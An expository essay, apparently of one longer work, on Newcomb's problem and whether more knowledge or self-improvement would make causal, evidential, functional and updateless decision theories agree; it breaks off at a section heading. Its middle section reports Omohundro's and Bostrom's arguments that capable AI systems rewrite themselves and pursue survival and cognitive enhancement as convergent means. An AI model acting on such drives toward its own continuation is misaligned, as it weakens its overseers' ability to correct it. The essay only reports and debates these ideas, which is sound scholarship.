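# Whether greater knowledge and logical competence resolve disagreements between decision theories

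## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what each option will lead to. An agent is anything that has beliefs and preferences and chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. Most decision theorists accept that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Each possible outcome of an act has a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The act's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

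The rule does not specify whether to use the probability of an outcome given the news that the agent performs the act, or how probable the act would make that outcome. The two usually match, but they differ in Newcomb-like problems, where the choice correlates with a relevant fact that it does not cause. Causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory (CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT) give conflicting advice about such problems, and argument has not resolved the disagreement between their supporters. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports the same deadlock. It is not obvious that new knowledge or the discovery of a reasoning error could end this dispute, as they can end others.

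### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor whose forecasts are right 99% of the time examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away.

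| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal states conditions that many write-ups omit. The predictor's 99% accuracy holds equally for people who take one box and people who take both. The chooser cannot now change what is in the boxes. She knows the whole set-up, cares only about the money, values each dollar equally, and will never play again, so she has no reputation to build.

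She must also believe that the 99% applies to her in particular. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can infer before deciding that her opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so the case is no longer a Newcomb problem.

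### The evidential and the causal answer

EDT is the view that one should choose the act that gives the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. As a formula, the value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is its probability given that the agent does *a*. The chooser treats her own act as a piece of news and asks how good that news would be. Counting one dollar as one unit of utility:

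One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT recommends one box, by a margin of $979,000.

The advice does not depend on a predictor anywhere near that good. Write R for the predictor's accuracy. One box comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor with an accuracy above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss, is enough. The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one; if it were only ten times as large, Neal notes, the threshold would be 55%. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everybody would take both boxes. EDT's sums at 60% give $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both, and Neal suspects that many people would in fact take one. The low threshold also makes the problem less fantastic than it sounds. Neal argues that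 somebody with enough money and flexible enough ethics could run such a game today, using nothing more than statistical differences between groups of people.

CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. There are several ways to write it down. A convenient one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to David Lewis, is

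C(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

where each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. The important feature is that P(K) stays the same whichever act she considers. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter: the opaque box is full, with some probability *p*, or it is empty, with probability 1 − *p*.

One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

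Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever *p* is. A chooser should therefore take both, whether they feel nearly sure that the million is there or nearly sure that it isn't.

The causal reasoner does not doubt the predictor. Robert Stalnaker, who proposed a causal formula for expected utility in a 1972 letter published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), pointed out that anyone who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will not get the million. If she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. A different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the boxes. The causal reasoner can therefore accept every conditional probability in the evidential sum while denying that she should use those probabilities to choose.

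One-boxers reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the two-boxers' answer by comparing the problem to air travel. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but a business-class ticket would not make anyone rich. Likewise, the one-boxers who got a million already had a full box in front of them, and they would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both.

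The same chapter has an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The chooser therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her without having to ask, and it seems odd to act against advice she knows to be sound. A one-boxer can answer that people who follow this advice tend to get $1,000. Both points are correct, which partly explains why the argument has lasted so long.

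EDT also faces a difficult case, the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is therefore evidence of cancer but does not cause it. CDT recommends smoking to those who enjoy it, while plain EDT recommends abstaining, even though abstaining protects nobody. Sjölander uses the case as a teaching example because it is relatively uncontroversial. Statisticians would recognise it as confounding, a correlation that comes from a common cause.

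### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

A second Newcomb-like problem, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), has no predictor. Two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical, must each cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither cares what the other gets.

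This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's act in place of the predictor's forecast. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. On CDT, *p* does not vary with the agent's own act, so cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. CDT therefore recommends defection, both copies defect, and each gets 1. On EDT, the agent's act is conclusive evidence that the copy does the same, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and EDT recommends cooperation. EDT can also recommend cooperation when the copy is inexact. If the other agent matches the first one's choice 90% of the time, cooperating has an evidential value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The two values are equal when the match rate falls to 75%.

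FDT also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. It is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the theory under that name. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and an accurate model of that agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. An FDT agent facing its copy therefore considers only two cases, one in which their shared procedure returns "cooperate" and both get 2, and one in which it returns "defect" and both get 1. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has a model of the agent's procedure, so the totals are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000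 for taking both. FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion does not model the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent expects the same risk of cancer whichever way it decides, and it smokes.

FDT requires a notion of what would follow if a computation had a different output from the one it has. Statements about this, which philosophers call logical counterfactuals, are awkward to evaluate. If a procedure returns "cooperate" on a given input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so an agent that asks what would happen if it returned "defect" is supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. In a critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions. Eight years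 after the FDT paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) described the notion as not yet mathematically well defined. CDT doesn't need logical counterfactuals, because the agent's physical act could have been different without any change to arithmetic.

UDT is the view that one should follow the policy that looks best from a fixed earlier standpoint, whatever one has since observed. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives all its memories and sense data as input and has to return an output. The program should choose by comparing what would follow from each possible output everywhere that it, or anything logically equivalent to it, runs. An agent facing an exact copy of itself has nothing to observe beforehand,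 so its policy is a single act, and UDT recommends cooperation for the same reason as FDT.

Policies make a difference when the agent sees something before it acts. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A chooser who sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so she should take both according to CDT and EDT. Under UDT she should leave the $1,000, because that policy looked best before she saw anything. The same is true under FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to formalise FDT with policies, so the line between FDT and UDT is not sharp. UDT also has stranger consequences. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent following UDT hands over $100 after learning that it has lost a coin toss, because if it had won, it would have been rewarded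 for being willing to pay.

### What an agent could come to know

An agent could learn facts about the world, facts about itself, or logical consequences of what it already knows. Each kind of knowledge could affect a Newcomb-like choice differently.

Facts about the world include the predictor's record, its method and the contents of the box. Once the chooser knows whether the million is there, EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. The predictor's method can also matter. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail, so the chooser couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the box to be filled, and Neal concludes that even CDT then recommends one box. The argument assumes that an accurate enough simulation has experiences like a person's. Even so, it shows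 that two people with the same decision theory could choose differently because they disagree about how the predictor works.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the choice of decision theory matters especially when acting teaches an agent something about itself (such as its habits, its inclinations or, for a program, its source code), and so about agents like it and what others expect of it. They add that AI systems may meet such situations more often than people do, since others can copy or inspect their code. An agent that already knows enough about itself may learn little from its act. One example is the philosophy student who can infer that her box is empty. Another may be a smoker who has noticed a strong craving, because the craving is already bad news and abstaining would not change that.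 Some defenders of EDT have argued along these lines that the theory, properly applied, recommends smoking after all.

An agent can have all the relevant facts and still not have worked out what they imply. Logical competence is the ability to work out what follows from what one already knows. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical or computational fact that has a definite answer the agent has not worked out. Dai's program has to handle logical uncertainty, because no real program can compute every consequence of returning one output instead of another. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the copy problem, the agent can read every line of its opponent's source code, which is identical to its own, and knows that the code will produce the same behaviour in both. But it can find out what the code does only by making the decision.

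Suppose an agent worked out with certainty, before choosing, that it would cooperate. The probability of defecting would then be zero, and EDT's formula would give no value for defecting, because a probability conditional on something with probability zero is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein count this among EDT's faults. So "complete knowledge" has to mean something like knowledge of everything except the choice itself, at least if EDT is to evaluate every option.

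### Factual and evaluative disagreement

Two housemates are going home late. One thinks the last bus leaves at 11:10 and the other thinks it leaves at 11:40. They could settle this by checking a timetable. It is a factual disagreement, one that would end if both sides had the same true beliefs about the world and about logic. Now suppose they have read the timetable and agree that a taxi costs $20 more than the bus and gets them home half an hour sooner, but one wants the taxi and the other wants the bus. This is an evaluative disagreement, which is about how to rank options or judge success, and it can persist when they share all factual beliefs.

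The standard Newcomb problem looks more like the taxi than the timetable. An EDT agent and a CDT agent can agree about the payoffs, the 99% figure, the fact that nobody will touch the boxes again, and that a person who takes one box will very probably find the million. The comparison is imperfect because one housemate cares about money and the other about time, whereas both agents want as much money as possible. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, denies that decision theories are competing theories of value. He argues that the causal and evidential theories rest on the same constraints on an agent's conditional preferences and beliefs, and so share a core account of valuing, but differ about the standpoint from which an agent should assess its acts. Soares and Fallenstein similarly hold that preferences do not fix the best act until one adds a method for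 working out what would happen under each act. People who rank all the outcomes alike can still have an evaluative disagreement, in the sense used here, about that standpoint or method, because it concerns how to rank options.

Decision theorists also disagree about what counts as doing well. Sjölander complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Schwarz's review shows how much the verdict depends on that definition. Someone who can already see the million does better by taking both boxes, while someone whose character the predictor hasn't yet examined does better by being the sort of person who takes only one. Schwarz and the defenders of FDT each find the other side's advice absurd in such cases, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its point from neutral premises.

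Much of the dispute between supporters of CDT and FDT could still be factual. There may be a fact about what would have happened if a computation had come out differently, and CDT's supporters may have failed to take it into account. If so, better reasoning might end the dispute. If there is no such fact, someone has to choose how to imagine the alternative, and it is unclear what further information would help. Would an agent that follows EDT and one that follows CDT still choose differently in Newcomb's problem if they had the same facts about the predictor, the same understanding of how they themselves work and the same logical competence?

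## The argument that capable agents will converge on one way of deciding

One reason to expect the two agents to end up agreeing is that capable agents may have a lot in common whatever their goals. If self-improvement leads them all to make decisions in the same way, then at least one of the two will abandon the theory it started with, whether CDT or EDT.

### From a chess robot to expected utility

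In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will arrive at the same architecture by learning and improving itself. The argument applies to any system that has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software. Doing so would be unusually valuable, since a better algorithm improves every future game, but also unusually risky, because a rewrite that slightly altered the goal could spoil all of those games. So the robot has a reason to study its own workings closely before it changes anything.

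The robot also has a reason to write its goal down. At first the goal may be hard to identify in the code. Later versions of the robot will make further changes, which can reliably serve the present goal only if that goal is clear. A system may also have several competing goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, and then it needs a way to weigh them. A utility function does this by giving every outcome a number.

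The last step is about how the system acts on those numbers, and here Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. On Omohundro's reading, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities, or else others can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will keep driving in circles, wasting time and energy. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money whatever happens.

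Markets and natural selection remove some of these weaknesses, but only the ones that cause losses in practice. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Its ancestors had lived without bumpers, so evolution had never corrected the mistake. A self-improving system can look for such weaknesses before they cause losses, and it has an incentive to remove each one if the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro concludes that such a system ends up as the rational agent of economics textbooks, whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

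The essay *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that the argument assumes the AI is already fairly rational. Some systems might not reach that level. For example, a supervised learning algorithm, which learns to reproduce the labels in a set of examples, might never start looking for its own irrationalities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a more cautious version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His thesis, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as survival and cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better is more likely to achieve its goals, even if its only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. For similar reasons, Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information.

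CDT and EDT agents both have reason to become better reasoners, but they may not count the same changes as improvements. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and the two agents disagree in Newcomb's problem about what counts as good means-ends reasoning. They may also find different means useful. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an EDT agent might adopt altruistic goals towards similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. A CDT agent that could not affect those agents would not have this reason.

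### What the expected utility theorem fixes

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a standard version with four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
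- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B.

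If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

The axioms do not determine which lottery an act amounts to. Take two lotteries with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem:

Lottery A: a 99% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing

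Lottery B: a 1% chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000

If a shop sold tickets for these at the same price and a machine drew the winners, an EDT agent and a CDT agent would both buy A, which is worth far more on average. The EDT agent thinks taking one box is like holding ticket A and taking both is like holding ticket B. The CDT agent thinks taking one box is like holding a ticket with some probability *p* of a million, and taking both is like holding the same ticket with $1,000 attached. Neither has to violate any of the axioms.

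Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show how little separates EDT from CDT by writing both in the same form. CDT's formula is Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where *a* is the act and *K* stands for facts that the act does not influence, such as the contents of the box. EDT's formula differs only in replacing P(K) with P(K | a), so both are expected utilities.

Omohundro also mentions later versions of the theorem, by Leonard Savage and others, which do not take the probabilities as given. In Savage's version an act has an outcome in each possible state of the world, and a state has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. This sounds like CDT, and it gives CDT's answer if the states are "box full" and "box empty". But one can also describe Newcomb's problem with different states:

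| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With these states, the expected utilities match EDT's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. A causal theorist will object that "predictor right" is not a proper state, since the chooser's act helps determine whether the forecast was right. This objection is reasonable but comes from CDT, not from Savage's axioms. Bales, who asks whether AI systems will maximise expected utility, sets aside the debate between EDT and CDT as largely independent of that question.

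### A seller who can predict the buyer

Exploitation might still determine which theory capable agents adopt. If others could take money from agents that follow one theory but not from agents that follow the other, a self-improving agent would have Omohundro's reason to abandon the exploitable theory.

Newcomb's problem is no help here, because a two-boxer only gains less than she might have. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a CDT agent gives away money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box he predicted the buyer would not choose. Both believe the prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

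An outsider would expect whichever box she buys to contain the money only 25% of the time:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT agrees with the outsider and recommends buying nothing. A CDT buyer reasons from her present beliefs about the boxes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ her probability that the seller predicted no purchase. Box 1 has money in it with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. The two add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least

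0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

so she buys it. As soon as she has paid, she agrees with the outsider, because her purchase is evidence about the prediction. CDT predictably leads her to regret the purchase.

A defender of CDT could object that "expects to lose" begs the question, since the dispute is about which expectations should guide choice. In response, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that she will follow CDT on Tuesday and that this will cost her $0.25 on average. On Monday she treats Tuesday's choice like any other event she can forecast, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Even if she switched to EDT on Monday, she would still pay to avoid the purchase if she expected to use CDT on Tuesday. An agent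 able to rewrite its own decision procedure would have a reason to do so before Tuesday.

The scheme does not need much accuracy, which weakens the causal theorists' reply that nobody could predict them well enough. If the seller is right 55% of the time, putting $2.10 in the boxes is enough, because the CDT buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents while an outsider expects her to lose 5.5 cents. People are not very good at being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

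If the buyer could toss a coin that the seller could not predict, she would gain on average. But under CDT she never strictly prefers to toss it, and a seller who saw her tossing it could empty both boxes.

Another defence is that demanding consistency between Monday and Tuesday is unfair. A CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines it, but without that commitment it would later take both boxes. Most decision theorists don't count this against CDT, because the agent can influence the prediction only at the earlier time. EDT has a similar inconsistency when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the defence in those cases but not in their own, where the seller makes the prediction before Monday and nothing relevant happens between Monday's choice and Tuesday's. The defence also doesn't apply to the version with a single sale.

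Causal theorists could instead modify the theory to accept only ratifiable choices, those that still look best once the agent is sure of making them. None of the three options is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure that she will take box 1 would prefer box 2, and one who is sure that she will take neither would prefer to buy one, because each probably contains $3. Causal theorists could also have the agent choose a whole policy on Monday and keep to it. This saves the $0.20 but makes no difference when there is only one decision.

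The most promising repair replaces the buyer's single set of probabilities with several. Some of these make box 1 probably empty, and others make box 2 probably empty. If she judges each option by the probabilities least favourable to it, both boxes look like bad purchases, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their case as a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they list this repair among the ways to avoid it. The repair is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's argument that agents should maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities to avoid exploitation, because here the agent has to stop doing so to avoid exploitation.

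### A letter about termites

EDT agents can also lose money to a predictor. In a case called XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and almost never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two", which here are termites and payment.) She receives the letter, which explains all this.

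If she pays, she can infer that the house is sound, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that it has termites, so she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the payment does nothing about termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them, and compare homeowners who would pay with homeowners who would refuse:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
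| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Willingness to pay changes who gets letters but not how many houses are infested. CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent reasons that paying cannot affect whether it has termites. The FDT agent reasons that, if it has termites and its procedure had returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen this and sent no letter, but the termites would still have been there.

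In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the victim is an AI system that trades shares. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. An EDT trader would pay any sum below $150 million after receiving a similar message.

An evidentialist can correctly point out that, among homeowners who get the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. This resembles the one-boxer's observation that people who take one box leave with a million, but it is less persuasive because the predictor sends the letter only to homeowners who fit the pattern.

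Some evidentialists' defence in the smoking case, that the smoker has already noticed her craving, does not work here either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the homeowner would pay even with perfect self-knowledge, because the letter has linked her payment to the state of the house. Requiring her choice to be ratifiable does not help, since paying still looks best to her when she is certain that she will pay. They also argue that she will refuse only if she gives paying a probability of zero, and that a theory offers little guidance if it depends on someone else to give her that belief.

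A better defence is that her evidence has changed. Before any letter comes, EDT recommends committing to refuse, because her willingness to pay becomes evidence about termites only once the letter arrives. Oesterheld and Conitzer list XOR blackmail among the cases where EDT is inconsistent over time, and they think an evidentialist can justify such shifts by pointing to the event that causes them. The shift can still cost her money. If the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who knows she would pay when the letter came expects this to cost her $990, so she would accept an offer to block the letter for $500. That leaves her $500 worse off, whether or not she has termites, than if she had turned down the offer and then ignored the letter. The CDT buyer loses her $0.20 in much the same way, except that no new evidence arrives between her two decisions.

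Evidentialists might also dismiss the predictor as far-fetched. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case without one. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, and in each of two rounds they show him a light. The light is red 90% of the time if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is also red. The captors erase his memory after each round. He is certain that he does the same thing at every red light, and he now sees one. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the lights are either both red, which leaves his confidence at 90%, or green then red, which cancel out and make it 50%. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his confidence should be somewhere in between. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it, although the coin has already landed. The argument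 depends on a disputed view of what someone in his position should believe, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept that it fails on one rival view.

FDT agents neither buy a box nor pay for the termite letter. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents FDT as the solution to counterexamples that trouble both older theories. Someone who expects convergence could therefore expect it to be on FDT. But the CDT agent with several sets of probabilities also keeps its money in both cases, since refusing to pay for the letter saves $1,000 whatever the chance of termites. The two agents would still disagree about Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent takes both boxes and the FDT agent takes one.

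### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

Bales doubts that avoiding exploitation would make an AI system maximise expected utility, partly because nobody has an exploitation argument for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some dreadful outcome, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of it. Paying the same amount for both may seem strange, but it does not guarantee a loss.

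Bales also argues that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour unless one adds something about what the agent values. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences may be circular, or it may prefer bananas at one moment, carrots at the next and apples after that, in which case each swap was worth the penny.

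A capable agent might also leave some weaknesses in place. Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has any. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to remove all its incoherent beliefs, since they do little harm to an agent that never bets or never meets a clever bookmaker. Bales adds that consistency takes effort. Full expected utility calculations quickly become unmanageable, and the same effort could go into learning about financial markets, where an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose money to people who know more. An agent with circular preferences might not even want to build a successor without them. If it prefers C to A, it does not want a successor that will pay to swap C for A.

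Bales thinks a weaker claim may survive: the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they are likely to face and where someone might take advantage of them. On that view, a CDT agent has little reason to change how it handles Newcomb-like problems if it never meets anyone able to predict its purchases. Software may be more exposed than people. Bales notes that some kinds of exploitation might become more likely if an adversary obtained an AI system's source code. The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case could use that code to predict which box the system would buy.

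## The view that better facts would end the dispute

EDT and CDT agents might also come to agree without any pressure from clever sellers. Some philosophers think the two theories seem to conflict only because something is missing, either from the agent's knowledge of itself or from the description of the case. They hold that adding the missing fact makes the theories recommend the same choice. If this is right, agents that keep learning will end up agreeing without changing their views of what makes a decision good.

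### Noticing the urge to smoke

One form of this idea is the tickle defence, the evidentialists' answer to the smoking lesion problem. On this defence, a smoker who notices her urge to smoke (the "tickle") already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would give her. The defence assumes that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, and that they can tell what they want.

In a made-up population of 1,000 people, half have the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 90% feel an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Among people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. The lesion affects who smokes only through the urge.

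| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feel the urge (500) | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Feel no urge (500) | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 450 | 365 (81%) | 550 | 135 (25%) |

A person who knows nothing about her urges has to use the bottom row. Her probability of having the lesion is about 25% if she abstains and 81% if she smokes. Suppose smoking has a value of 10 to her and the lesion has a value of −100. The evidential value of smoking is then 10 − 81 = −71 and that of abstaining is −25, so EDT recommends abstaining. A person who knows that she feels the urge can use the top row, where the probability of the lesion is 90% whether she smokes or not. The evidential value of smoking is now 10 − 90 = −80 and that of abstaining is −90, so EDT recommends smoking by a margin of 10, as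 CDT does.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes how the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended the defence to cases without an obvious urge. Eells assumed that a common cause can affect what a rational person does only by affecting her beliefs and desires, which then make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she can't learn anything more about the cause from her act. In Jeffrey's version, people act on the beliefs and preferences they have at the end of deliberation, and by then, he thought, they learn nothing new from the act.

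The defence works only if the agent can observe whatever influences its choice. A program might act on a utility function that its belief-forming part cannot access. It could then learn about that function only by observing its own acts, so those acts would still be informative.

A lesion might also affect people's choices without affecting their desires. Neal imagines a population in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts, but the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking. People with the lesion have no special urge to notice, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining again. Eells had ruled this out because he held that rational people all use the correct rule. Neal replies that many people have made mistakes about decision theory for decades, whichever side is right. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, finds the idea absurd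 because a lesion that makes people smoke would surely do so even among people who have never heard that smoking is evidence of anything. Neal responds by supposing that everyone has heard. The story is far-fetched, and it works only if people don't know which rule they use until they use it, since a lifelong follower of CDT could treat that fact about herself as her tickle.

### Thinking one's way to two boxes

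If the tickle defence worked for Newcomb's problem, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The predictor must have detected something about the chooser, and a chooser who thought carefully enough about her own inclinations might detect it too. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation to test whether it leads to taking both boxes.

EDT favours one box as long as taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, because a 0.1% chance of $1,000,000 is worth the $1,000 the chooser gives up. In Skyrms's model, as Huttegger sets it out, the chooser begins undecided and grows more confident that she will do whichever act currently looks better. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her act gives her less evidence, so taking one box raises the probability of the million by less. At first the increase is large and she leans towards one box. As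 she leans further, the increase shrinks to 0.1 points, where both acts look equally good. If she leaned any further, taking both would look better and she would lean back, so she remains nearly but not quite sure that she will take one box. She settles on both boxes only if she was already close to certain at the start that she would take both.

Huttegger thinks the deliberator stops too soon. Her act still carries some information about the box then, so she has more to learn about herself, and a sophisticated deliberator would keep deliberating. If the gap keeps closing, it falls below 0.1 points and taking both boxes looks better. She then ends up certain that she will take both, wherever she began. Huttegger doesn't claim that this reconciles the theories in every case. They can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

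The result depends on assuming that reflection removes the correlation, which the usual statement of Newcomb's problem rules out. The chooser has to believe that the 99% figure applies to her in particular, and Neal requires her to believe this even when she knows how her deliberations are going. If she feels drawn to one box and then takes both, she should still be 99% sure that the opaque box is empty. So the tickle defence can't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem. At most, it shows that people who know themselves well don't face that problem. Ahmed similarly says of the smoking lesion that someone who can feel the tickle isn't facing a case that could distinguish EDT from CDT.

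### A predictor who sorts people into groups

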